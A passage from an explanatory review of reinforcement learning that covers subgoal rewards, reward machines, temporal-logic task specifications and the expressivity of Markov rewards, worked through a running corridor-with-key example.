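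With a reward only at the goal, the planner needs one sweep for each step from the start to the goal before the agent can follow the values there. If subgoals are also rewarded, and every route must pass through all of them in a fixed order, the number of sweeps falls to the number of steps in the longest gap between consecutive rewards. The agent still takes the shortest path. In one 4 × 4 grid, two subgoals reduce the number of sweeps from 8 to 3.

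The corridor fits this result if the bonus is for picking up the key, which can happen only once. The gaps are three and six steps, so the number of sweeps falls from 9 to 6. A second bonus for first reaching cell 3 with the key would reduce it to 3. The state would then have to record whether the agent has already received the second bonus, and the states of an automaton can provide this kind of memory.

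If the agent gets a bonus of 0.5 for being in cell 0 with the key, it can collect that bonus on every step it stays there. It could push against the left wall forever for a return of 5, while reaching the goal gives a return of at most 1.

Zhai and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Pac-Man. After 1,000 training episodes, a learner given an extra point for each food pellet won 78% of its games, compared with 0.6% for a learner with no added reward. A third learner, given a point for each pellet and another for each step it survived, concentrated on dodging the ghost and won 2.5%. After 2,500 episodes it won only 12.9%, while the learner with no added reward had reached 96%.

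When several routes lead to the goal through different subgoals, and the goal's reward is not much larger than the bonuses, the agent heads for the nearest subgoal, then the next nearest, and so on until it can reach the goal directly. It needs fewer sweeps but may take a longer route.

Rewarding subgoals can lead an agent to take a longer route. In a grid with three routes to the goal, the agent received 2 points for each key it picked up and each door it opened. With a goal reward of 10, Q-learning settled on a 24-step route that earned 12 bonus points, although the shortest route takes 12 steps and has fewer doors. With γ = 0.9, the extra 12 steps reduce the discounted value of the goal reward by only about 2.2, less than the additional bonuses are worth. With a goal reward of 1,000, the same delay reduces that value by about 225, and the agent learned the short route. After 150 episodes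 it won every trial but still took 22.5 steps on average. After 3,150 episodes the average was 12.2.

The gain in speed can be large. In the same research, on a similar grid with three routes, the learner with bonuses for keys and doors reached the goal in 90 of 100 trials after 40 episodes, while the learner without them reached it in 3.

### The best options are hard to find

Good subgoals save a lot of work, but finding the best ones is hard in general. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, consider options with exactly one starting state and one stopping state. They prove that finding the smallest set of these options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of sweeps is NP-hard, even when actions have no random effects. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size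 of the task.

The proof uses set cover, the classic hard problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element. Jinnai and colleagues turn each element and each set into a state. From an element, the agent can step to any set that contains it, and every set is two steps from the goal. Elements are therefore three steps from the goal, but value iteration has to finish in two sweeps. An option that jumps from a set to the goal brings all of that set's elements within two steps of the goal. So k options are enough exactly when k sets cover all the elements.

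Approximate answers are hard to guarantee too. For tasks without randomness, the researchers' algorithm finds a set of options larger than the best by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the task's size, and no fast algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. If the task involves randomness, then under a similar assumption no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result than adding every candidate option.

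The algorithms also take more computation than solving the task itself, so they are useful for judging other methods rather than for planning. The result concerns the worst case in planning with a known model. A designer can still recognize that a particular door needs a key, but the result means that a general method for choosing subgoals has to rely on rules of thumb or on knowledge of the task.

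### Necessary steps that earn nothing

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, examine tasks in which the agent must reach a subgoal but gets no reward for doing so. They treat the task as a graph, with states as points and transitions as arrows. A bottleneck is a minimum directed cut, which is the smallest set of arrows that separates the starting states from the goal. All arrows between the two sides must lead towards the goal's side. A bottleneck has "zero-incentive dynamics" if no transition in it gives a reward higher than the task's ordinary reward for a step.

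Two transitions in the corridor meet this definition, picking up the key and taking the final step into cell 6. Picking up the key has zero-incentive dynamics. The step from cell 3 to cell 2 is also necessary, but it does not count because the agent can step back. Read strictly, the definition also excludes a hallway that the agent can cross in both directions, which is the standard example of a bottleneck in other work. The remaining subgoals are much like the one-way subgoals of Zhai and colleagues.

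Molinghen and Lenaerts first show that the share of transitions that earn a reward is a poor measure of difficulty. In a 5 × 5 grid, 3 of 101 transitions led to the exit and earned a reward. They then disabled between one and four unrewarded transitions, which raised the share from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%. An agent that explored at random for 200,000 steps reached the exit less often as the share increased. The change in share is tiny, and removing the right transitions is bound to make the exit harder to find. The example refutes the idea that denser rewards always make a task easier, but it does not show how often they fail to do so.

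Their main test uses the Laser Learning Environment, a small grid world for several agents. Each agent can block laser beams of its own colour so that the others can pass, and dies if it enters a beam of another colour. The reward is 1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit and -1 for dying, but there is no reward for getting past a laser.

On a map with four agents and three lasers, the researchers trained two methods designed to use subgoals. MASER uses expected return to pick subgoals from stored experience, then rewards the agents for reaching them. In HAVEN, a high-level agent assigns subgoals to the others. After 4 million steps, neither did better than VDN, a standard method for training cooperating agents without subgoals. When the researchers added a reward for getting past each laser, all the methods they tested solved the map completely.

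Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that MASER and HAVEN implicitly need a subgoal to be rewarded before they can recognize it. This would make sense for MASER in particular, since expected return is little help in identifying a step that no reward has yet followed.

Another experiment varied when the reward came. On a simpler map with two lasers, each agent's first crossing of each laser earned a reward either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. Averaged over 30 training runs, agents trained with VDN learned better policies the shorter the delay. The density of rewards was the same in all five conditions, because agents received any pending rewards when time ran out. Agents with no reward for crossing learned much more slowly than those rewarded immediately.

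The comparison between delays is less confounded than the comparison with no reward. In the rewarded runs, each agent also received as input how long ago it had crossed each laser, which is useful in itself. Some of the advantage may come from that input rather than from the reward.

The paper also misprints the formula for these rewards. The researchers used potential-based shaping, which gives each state s a number φ(s), its potential, and rewards changes in potential in a way that leaves the best policies unchanged. The paper prints the added term as γφ(s) − φ(s′), but the 1999 original by Ng, Harada and Russell is γφ(s′) − φ(s). With the paper's potential function, the printed formula would penalize the agents for crossing a laser, while the original rewards them. Since the rewarded agents learned to cross, the error is probably in the text and not in the experiments.

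Molinghen and Lenaerts conclude that no existing method overcomes zero-incentive dynamics, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. All their learning experiments used small grid worlds with several agents, and none included a novelty bonus, which could reward agents for reaching the unfamiliar area behind a laser. They also tested one method of finding bottlenecks automatically by looking for the links between densely connected parts of the graph. The method worked well for one agent, less clearly for two and not at all for three, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

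### What makes a subgoal good

Researchers have no agreed standard for a good subgoal. Klissarov and colleagues say that what makes structure good, and which problems benefit from it, are open questions. They organize the field by what subgoals can improve: exploration, identifying which earlier decisions led to a result, and transfer to new tasks. Subgoals can also help with planning and make an agent's behaviour easier for people to understand.

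A policy over single actions can always represent the best behaviour, so options can only make that behaviour easier to find. An agent restricted to a poor set of options may be unable to find it at all. Discovering options can also take more experience and computation than solving the task directly, so it saves effort overall only if the agent uses them often enough.

Leaving the choice to the agent does not solve the problem either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of "option collapse", in which an agent learns several options that behave almost identically. One remedy it lists is to take subgoals from the structure of the task, which again requires someone to know that structure.

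Even in the corridor, the best subgoal depends on what the designer wants to improve. The table compares two one-time rewards, one for picking up the key and one for first reaching cell 3 with it. The search times are averages for an agent that chooses every step at random.

| Added reward | Steps to the first reward | Longest search between rewards | Sweeps of value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
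| None | 66 | 66 | 9 |
| Key | 24 | 42 | 6 |
| Cell 3 with the key | 36 | 36 | 6 |
| Both | 24 | 30 | 3 |

If the designer can add only one reward, rewarding the agent for getting the key lets it receive its first reward sooner, while rewarding it for reaching cell 3 with the key shortens the longest search. For a planner, the two choices are equally good.

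## How can a sequence of subgoals be written in a formal language?

In the corridor task, the agent has to reach two subgoals in order: getting the key, then entering cell 6. A reward machine specifies both the subgoals and their order. It is a finite automaton, so it has a limited number of states and moves between them in response to events in the environment, and it outputs a reward at every step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines these machines and shows how an agent can learn faster by using them.

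### A reward machine for the corridor

In its simple form, a reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set of states U, including a starting state
- a set of final states, which end the task
- a transition function δ_u(u, σ), which gives the next state when the machine is in state u and reads the set of events σ
- a reward function δ_r(u, σ), which gives the reward for that step

In the general form, each state outputs a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses. Recent papers often divide the final states into successes and failures. For example, *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, uses one accepting state and one rejecting state.

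The events come from a labelling function L(s, a, s′), a program that checks each step and returns the named events that occurred. In the corridor, it returns "key" when the agent arrives in cell 0, "goal" when it arrives in cell 6, and nothing otherwise. The machine then needs only three states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key (start) | key | has key | 0 |
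| no key | anything else | no key | 0 |
| has key | goal | finished (final) | 1 |
| has key | anything else | has key | 0 |

The designer can add a bonus of 0.5 for the key by changing the reward in the first row. The agent can collect this bonus only once, because no transition leads back to "no key". A second bonus, for first reaching cell 3 with the key, would require a fourth state.

The machine also provides memory. Until now, the agent's state has recorded whether it holds the key. If the agent sees only its cell number, no rule that assigns one fixed move to each cell can solve the task, because cell 3 needs one move before the pick-up and a different one after. An agent that also sees the machine's state can go left in "no key" and right in "has key".

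In the corridor, the past affects where the agent can move, because the door stays shut without the key. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed reward machines for tasks where the past affects only the reward. In one task, the agent has to deliver coffee to an office. It can enter the office at any time, but earns the reward only if it has fetched coffee first. This reward is non-Markovian because it depends on whether the agent has fetched coffee, which the agent's position does not record. It becomes Markovian if the state also includes the machine's state. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a reward machine as a summary of the "reward-relevant history".

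### Four ways to learn with a machine

The simplest method is to run an ordinary learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, on pairs of environment state and machine state. The machine state gives the agent the memory it needs, but the agent still has to discover by trial and error what the machine rewards.

The second method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), uses the fact that the agent has the machine's full definition. After a real step from s to s′, the agent can calculate what would have happened in every other machine state ū:

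reward = δ_r(ū, L(s, a, s′)), next machine state = δ_u(ū, L(s, a, s′))

The agent learns from all of these experiences at once. If it enters the office without coffee, it gets no reward, but it still learns a way to reach the office that it can use once it has coffee.

This calculation assumes that the environment would have moved the agent to the same s′ whatever the machine's state, which is false in the corridor because of the lock. If the agent pushes against the door without the key, it stays in cell 5, and CRM would wrongly record that it would also have stayed there with the key. Including the key in the environment state prevents this error but makes CRM useless, because its extra experiences would then describe impossible combinations, such as an agent without the key in the machine state "has key".

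CRM does help in a version of the corridor where the door is always open but cell 6 gives a reward only after a visit to cell 0. An agent that starts in cell 3 and moves at random has an even chance of reaching cell 6 before cell 0. If it does, Q-learning alone learns nothing from the visit, while CRM immediately learns that the same step would earn 1 in the state "has key". Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with Q-learning eventually finds an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but the proof relies on the same assumption about the environment.

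A third method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), creates an option for each transition in the machine, so the designer doesn't need to specify subgoals separately. In the corridor, these options would be "fetch the key" and "go to the goal". A higher-level policy chooses among the options, and each option stops when the machine's state changes. Its reward is the machine's usual reward plus a bonus for causing the intended transition, and the designer can set a penalty for causing a different one.

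However, each option learns to finish as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. In the office world, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another would shorten the whole trip. HRM can therefore learn a worse policy than CRM. The corridor has only one key, so this problem would not arise there.

The last method adds a shaping reward that it calculates from the machine alone. It treats every transition as a one-step action and uses value iteration to find the value v(u) of each machine state. With γ = 0.9, "has key" has a value of 1 and "no key" a value of 0.9. The method then applies potential-based shaping, adding γφ(next state) − φ(state) to the reward, where φ(u) is −v(u), or 0 for final states.

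| Step in the corridor | Task reward | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any step without the key, before the pick-up | 0 | 0.09 |
| Picking up the key | 0 | 0 |
| Any later step before the goal | 0 | 0.1 |
| Entering cell 6 with the key | 1 | 1 |

Picking up the key earns no extra reward itself, but it slightly raises the rewards on later steps. The added rewards have a total discounted value of 0.9 for any policy, so the direct route has a return of 1.33 and never finishing has a return of 0.9. The machine also contains no distances, and it gives the starting state a value of 0.9, although the true value is 0.43.

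In the coffee task, stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode without a task reward, but shaping adds a reward for moving to a final state, which is 0.9 before the agent has coffee and 1 afterwards. The best policy does not change, because an agent that waited forever would collect the same amount in small instalments. But a learner that has not yet experienced those later rewards may at first prefer to break a decoration.

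### What the machines achieved

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods in several environments. Their baseline learner also received the machine's state, so any advantage over this baseline came from using the machine's structure and not just from having a memory.

In the office world, the tasks included delivering coffee or mail and patrolling four locations without breaking decorations. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally, far ahead of Q-learning. HRM learned faster at first but settled on slightly worse policies. Q-learning fell much further behind in a grid world based on Minecraft, where the agent had to collect materials and make objects. One task was to get iron and wood in either order and then use a factory to make a bridge.

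The largest differences appeared with a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints to control. In one task, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 each time it ran from point A to point B and back. Over 20 runs, it averaged nine laps in 1,000 steps with CRM and about six with HRM. The baseline learner did no better than chance, even after 30 million training steps. HRM did worse because the robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, whereas with CRM it learned to slow down before turning.

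The researchers designed a second task to favour HRM. The robot had to run past a series of points and earned the reward of 1,000 only at the last one. With HRM, it got there in fewer than 90 steps. With CRM, it took 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. Counterfactual experience helps little here because a robot that has not yet reached the end is unlikely to earn the final reward in any machine state. HRM can still reward the robot for reaching each point.

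Shaping improved Q-learning and CRM in the grid worlds but made HRM worse. It also made every method worse in a continuous environment where the agent had to touch moving balls in a given order and all the methods used neural networks to learn several tasks. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *LTL and Beyond* (2019). Over 30 runs per environment, shaping helped an earlier version of CRM in both grid worlds but not in the environment with the balls. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, but the guarantee doesn't cover how fast a neural network will learn them.

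CRM and HRM need less experience to learn but can require much more computation. In experiments on learning several Minecraft tasks, an average run took 1.3 minutes with Q-learning, 49 minutes with CRM and 62 minutes with HRM. The extra computation is worthwhile if each step in the environment is slow, but less so in a fast simulator. The experiments also assumed that the labelling function is always correct.

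### Writing the task as a formula

For longer tasks, a designer may prefer to write down conditions and let a program build the machine. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such conditions. It adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not", including "next", "until", "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). The corridor task is

◇(key ∧ ◇goal)

This means that at some point the agent gets the key, and at that point or later it reaches the goal. One of the examples from Camacho and colleagues is the bridge task:

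◇(got wood ∧ ◇used factory) ∧ ◇(got iron ∧ ◇used factory)

The formula requires the factory to come after both materials, which can come in either order. Another formula, □¬near zombie, means that the agent must never be near a zombie.

Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, so no finite amount of experience can confirm that an "always" condition holds. The finite-trace version, LTLf, uses the same notation but evaluates formulas on finite sequences, so an agent satisfies □¬near zombie if it is never near a zombie during the episode.

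Camacho and colleagues turn formulas into rewards by using pairs (r : φ). The agent earns r on every step at which its history so far satisfies φ. For the corridor, the designer could write (1 : ◇(key ∧ ◇goal)). The agent earns this reward only once, because the episode ends when it reaches the goal.

Adding (0.5 : ◇key) as a bonus for the key would be a mistake, because ◇key remains true once the agent has picked up the key, so the agent receives 0.5 on every later step. Staying in the corridor forever then has a return of 4.05, higher than the 2.54 for going straight to the goal. The formula describes the subgoal correctly but doesn't specify when to give the reward. A version of LTL with operators for the past can express the intended condition, that the agent reaches the key now and has not reached it at any earlier time.

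### Translating formulas into machines

Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a common format for many specification languages, so that researchers don't have to design a new learning algorithm for each one. To translate a specification, a program first converts each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts exactly the event sequences that satisfy the formula. It then combines the automata into one reward machine, which runs them in parallel and outputs the reward r whenever the automaton for its formula φ is in an accepting state.

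For the corridor, the automata for the goal formula and for the first pick-up of the key have three states each. The combined machine therefore has at most nine states, of which the agent can reach only four. A designer could draw an equivalent three-state machine by hand, by attaching the reward for the key directly to the pick-up transition.

The same method works for LTLf, past-time LTL, regular expressions, and parts of TLA+ (a language for checking computer systems) and Golog (a language for programming agents). It also works for LTL formulas whose truth can be determined from a finite sequence, such as the one for the corridor. The regular expression for the corridor is "any events except key, then key, then any events except goal, then goal".

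In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows double-exponentially with the length of the LTL formula being translated. A function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 for n = 3 and over four billion for n = 5. Camacho and colleagues note that existing translation tools nevertheless work well in practice.

Tasks that continue forever, such as visiting two rooms again and again, need a different kind of automaton and a carefully chosen reward. Shao (2025) argues in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that existing methods with optimality guarantees for such tasks are impractical, because they need too much experience and it is unclear how to set their important parameters. Shao proposes an algorithm that is also provably optimal but needs less experience.

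### Deriving the order from a plan

A symbolic planning model can show why the key has to come first, which the machine and the formula do not. It lists actions with their preconditions and effects. For the corridor, "fetch the key" has the effect "has key", and "enter cell 6" has "has key" as a precondition. A planning program can work out the order from these two facts.

*Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2019) turns such plans into reward machines. A plan with a fixed order becomes a chain of states, with a reward of 1 at the end. If the plan only partly fixes the order, each machine state records which actions the agent has completed. The agent then chooses only options that advance the machine.

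The researchers trained the options first and then tested the agent on new goals in the office and Minecraft worlds. With this restriction, the agent found good policies after very little further training. Agents that could choose any option needed up to ten times as many steps just to match an agent that followed one fixed plan. The restricted agent also did better than the fixed-plan agent, because it could choose the most convenient order for its starting position. The method depends on a good enough planning model of the environment, which the researchers supplied themselves.

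A reward machine can become very large when subtasks can be completed in any order, because it needs a state for each combination of completed subtasks. Ten subtasks produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) proposes numeric reward machines, which can instead track how many subtasks remain. Counting makes the machine much smaller, but the machine no longer breaks the task into parts that the agent can learn one at a time.

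### A language built from subgoals

SPECTRL, the language that *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) presents, describes a task directly in terms of subgoals. It has four constructions:

- "achieve b": reach a state where condition b holds
- "φ ensuring b": complete φ while b holds throughout
- "φ₁; φ₂": complete φ₁ and then φ₂
- "φ₁ or φ₂": complete either one

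The corridor task is written "achieve key; achieve goal". The original system converted each specification into an automaton with shaped rewards. Its success rate came close to 100% in every run on five of the seven test specifications, and in four of five runs on the other two.

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents DiRL, a learning algorithm for the language. DiRL turns the specification into a graph in which each point is a subgoal and each arrow is a subtask. The agent learns a separate policy for each arrow and estimates its probability of success, P. Each arrow has length −log P. Adding lengths along a route corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest route has the highest estimated chance of success.

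Suppose a robot has to reach room A or room B, and then room C. It reaches A with probability 0.9 and then C with probability 0.8, so the route through A succeeds 72% of the time. It reaches B with probability 0.99 but then C with probability only 0.3, so the route through B succeeds about 30% of the time. An agent that considered only the first subgoal would choose B, even though the route through A is more likely to succeed.

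DiRL searches the graph with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores the routes with the lowest total weight first. It trains the policy for an arrow only when the search needs that arrow's weight, so it can skip subtasks on poor routes. It also trains each policy from the states where the previous policy ends, because a policy trained to start from the middle of a doorway may fail if the robot usually arrives at the edge.

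Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on five increasingly long tasks in a world of 16 rooms, with 10 runs per task. DiRL learned good policies for all five, while none of the other methods, which included HRM and an earlier relative of CRM, succeeded beyond the second. The experience DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. A method that had no memory of completed subgoals did poorly on most tasks, as the corridor example would suggest. DiRL also did best on a task in which a simulated robot arm had to approach a block, grasp it, lift it and move it to a target.

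The researchers attribute DiRL's advantage over reward machines to planning at the level of subgoals, where HRM has to learn the best choices by trial and error. However, DiRL assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited, as did the simplest version of Go-Explore. The researchers suggest that a robot without this ability could use its earlier policies to return to the required state. DiRL also commits to one sequence of subgoals, although the best sequence may depend on exactly where the agent enters a room. SPECTRL has no construction for repeating a subtask until a condition holds, which reward machines can express with a loop.

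### Goals that people invent

In all these experiments, researchers chose the tasks. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to invent goals instead. Each participant explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and made up a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into a programming language they adapted from one for planning problems.

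Each program specifies what the player has to do and how to score it, and can also specify a setup and an ending. In one game, the player has to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. An interpreter turns the program into a state machine and calculates the score from a recording of someone playing. The researchers modelled the interpreter on reward machines.

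The five most frequent structures accounted for 47.5% of all uses across the games, which suggests that a small vocabulary can describe much of what people invent. But half of the 126 structures appeared only once, and the researchers had to extend the language as they translated more games.

They then built a program that generates new games. It learned to distinguish the human games from randomly altered versions of them, then searched for varied games that it scored as similar to the human ones. When 100 people rated the games, generated games of the same general types as the human ones received similar ratings to them on all seven questions, including how fun and human-like they were. Generated games of new types scored about 1.4 points lower than the human games for human-likeness on a five-point scale. Their parts often made sense individually but did not fit together.

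The study is good evidence that programs can represent many playful goals, but its selection of games favoured this result. The researchers included only games with a scoring system, and left out six games as unclear or underspecified and two more as too complex. They also acknowledge that they don't know how to write a goal such as "I want to do well in school" as a program. They did not train any agents on the games, so they did not test whether the scores would help an agent learn.

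### Adding more memory

A finite machine can distinguish only a fixed number of situations, so it cannot check that an agent has retraced its path however long it is. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the most recent item. In the paper's example, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine stores each move on the way in. On the way out, it removes the moves one by one and checks that the agent makes the opposite move each time.

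If the policy has to use the entire stack, the learning problem becomes much larger, because four directions and up to ten stored moves give about 1.4 million possible stacks. In the maze, however, the agent only needs the top item to choose its next move, which leaves five cases: one for each direction and one for an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, a policy that uses only the top few items can do as well as one that uses the entire stack.

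Other extensions add counters. A machine with two or more counters can in principle perform any computation, so it can express more than a machine with one stack. However, the agent may have to learn a separate policy for every combination of counts. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds variables, which allow a reward for any number of A events followed by the same number of B events. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) leaves the memory unchanged but makes the outputs probability distributions, so a machine can describe a mining task in which the reward varies with the purity of the ore.

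## What can these formal languages not express?

Stacks, counters and variables let a reward machine describe more tasks, but every such language still has limits. These limits are easiest to see in the simplest language, an ordinary reward function, which is Markov because the reward on each step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward, a claim he called the reward hypothesis.

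### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, test this idea for Markov rewards. They separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent, and they consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
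- an ordering of trajectories, such as preferring to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or a subgoal within 20

A reward function captures a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same return from the start and every other policy has a lower return. It captures an ordering of policies if their returns follow that ordering.

In the corridor, the agent has to choose a move in 11 states, five without the key and six with it. That makes 2¹¹, or 2,048, policies that assign one fixed move to each state:

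| Policies that | Number | Return from the task | Return with a one-time bonus of 0.5 for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach the goal | 4 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| fetch the key but never reach the goal | 252 | 0 | 0.41 |
| never fetch the key | 1,792 | 0 | 0 |

The task's own reward captures the set of four successful policies. It doesn't capture the ordering that ranks fetching the key and then stopping above never fetching it, but the reward with the bonus does. So a stepping stone can be part of what the designer wants, and an ordinary reward can express it.

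Other tasks are out of reach. Suppose the agent walks through two rooms, each with a left door and a right door that lead to the same place. It has to use one left door and one right door, in either order. Let the rewards be a for left and b for right in the first room, and c for left and d for right in the second. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

- left, then right: a + 0.9d
- right, then left: b + 0.9c
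- left both times: a + 0.9c
- right both times: b + 0.9d

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + 0.9(c + d), and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both do better than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. This is a version of Abel and colleagues' main counterexample, and they show that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor doesn't help. A reward machine solves the problem because its state can record which door the agent used first, so it can reward the other one.

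Their other counterexample, two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, is less troubling. Similarly, the four successful policies in the corridor differ only in what the agent would do in cells 4 and 5 without the key, and it never reaches those states. If a designer accepted one of the four and rejected the others, no reward function could capture the task, but the designer would lose nothing by accepting all four.

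### Checking whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards:

V_π(start) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a), where the sum is over all states s and actions a

Here ρ_π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The algorithm calculates ρ_π for each policy it compares and treats the rewards R(s, a) as unknowns. It requires all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state to have a return lower by at least ε. It then uses a linear program, a standard method for optimizing under such constraints, to make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is zero, no reward function captures the task.

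Comparing neighbours is enough because an agent can improve any policy one state at a time until it is the best possible. A path of improvements that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour to enter it, so if the acceptable policies are better than all the neighbours, they are better than every other policy too. In the corridor, the algorithm has to compare the four successful policies with 36 neighbours instead of all 2,044 unsuccessful policies.

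The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and of the task description, but the description can be very large. A full ordering of the corridor's policies would have 2,048 entries. The problem becomes NP-hard if the reward can take only a fixed, finite set of values. The designer also has to know the environment, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

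To see how common the failures are, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. Failures therefore occur outside contrived cases too, although a designer's tasks are unlikely to resemble random sets of policies.

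### When a single number is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the question from the other side and ask what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They describe a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. Four of their conditions are the classic axioms of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

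- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

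These four axioms guarantee a utility u for every history, and the designer could reward each step by the amount it adds to u. But that amount may depend on everything that happened before, so calculating it can require a complete memory of the past. A fifth axiom, which the researchers call temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. In terms of utility, it requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

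for every step t and all continuations A and B. In other words, putting the same step before two futures can shrink the difference between them but cannot create or reverse it. The researchers prove that a Markov reward expresses a preference exactly when all five axioms hold. The discount γ(t) may vary from step to step, which the usual model of a task does not allow.

The coffee task from the office world shows what the fifth axiom excludes. Let A be entering the office and B staying outside. If the agent has no coffee, the two are equally good, so u(A) − u(B) is 0. If t is the step of fetching coffee, the axiom makes the difference after t equal to γ(t) × 0, which is also 0. But the task is to deliver coffee, so entering should be better than staying outside once the agent has it. We can again fix this by enlarging what counts as an observation, and Bowling and colleagues allow for this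 by letting the designer, who provides the reward, observe more than the agent does.

Some goals violate the other axioms, and memory alone does not help with them. Suppose a designer wants as many deliveries as possible while keeping the expected number of collisions below a limit. A careful plan that stays below the limit is better than a fast plan that exceeds it. But if each plan has a 50% chance of being replaced by the same very safe one, both may satisfy the limit, and the fast plan becomes better because it makes more deliveries. This reversal violates independence. Completeness is also open to dispute, because someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy without considering them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without such incomparable values.

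The two results are compatible. Ordinary rewards can express goals that satisfy the axioms, and including more information in the state lets them express many more. Researchers still disagree about whether goals that violate the axioms are legitimate or confused, and no theorem about rewards can settle that question.

### Comparing 17 formalisms

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying a goal. They count formalism X as at least as expressive as Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ordering of policies that Y can. The policies may involve randomness, but they choose actions based only on the environment's current state.

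By this measure, reward machines can express everything Markov rewards can, and more. LTL and reward machines can each express some things the other cannot. An LTL formula ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it. In an environment without randomness, that probability is either 0 or 1 for a policy with fixed moves, so one formula can separate such policies into at most two groups and cannot rank the three groups in the corridor table. The pairs of rewards and formulas that Camacho and colleagues use avoid this problem because they can attach different rewards to different formulas.

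LTL can also rank policies in ways that no reward machine can. Take the formula □¬near zombie and a policy that steps near a zombie with probability ε on every step. If ε is 0, the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. If ε is above 0, the policy will eventually break the rule, so that probability drops to 0. A discounted penalty of 1 for each such step instead gives a value of −10ε when γ = 0.9, which changes smoothly. To reproduce the formula's ordering, a reward machine would have to give the same value to every policy with ε above 0 and a higher value to the policy with ε = 0. Subramani and colleagues prove that the values from Markov rewards and reward machines always change smoothly with the policy, which rules out such a jump.

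More expressive formalisms exist, but they tend to take a lot of work from the designer. One combines several reward functions, and needs one for each combination of state, action and next state to reach its full expressive power. The corridor has 12 states, including the goal, and 2 actions, so it would need 12 × 2 × 12 = 288 reward functions. In the most general formalism, the designer has to specify the whole ordering of policies directly.

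Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominant in expressive power and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. They prove the claim about expressive power, but the claim about optimization is partly a judgement. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, but did not study the trade-off between expressive power and tractability. They acknowledge that some of their results depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as an unlimited number of reward functions.

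### Formulas that no agent can learn reliably

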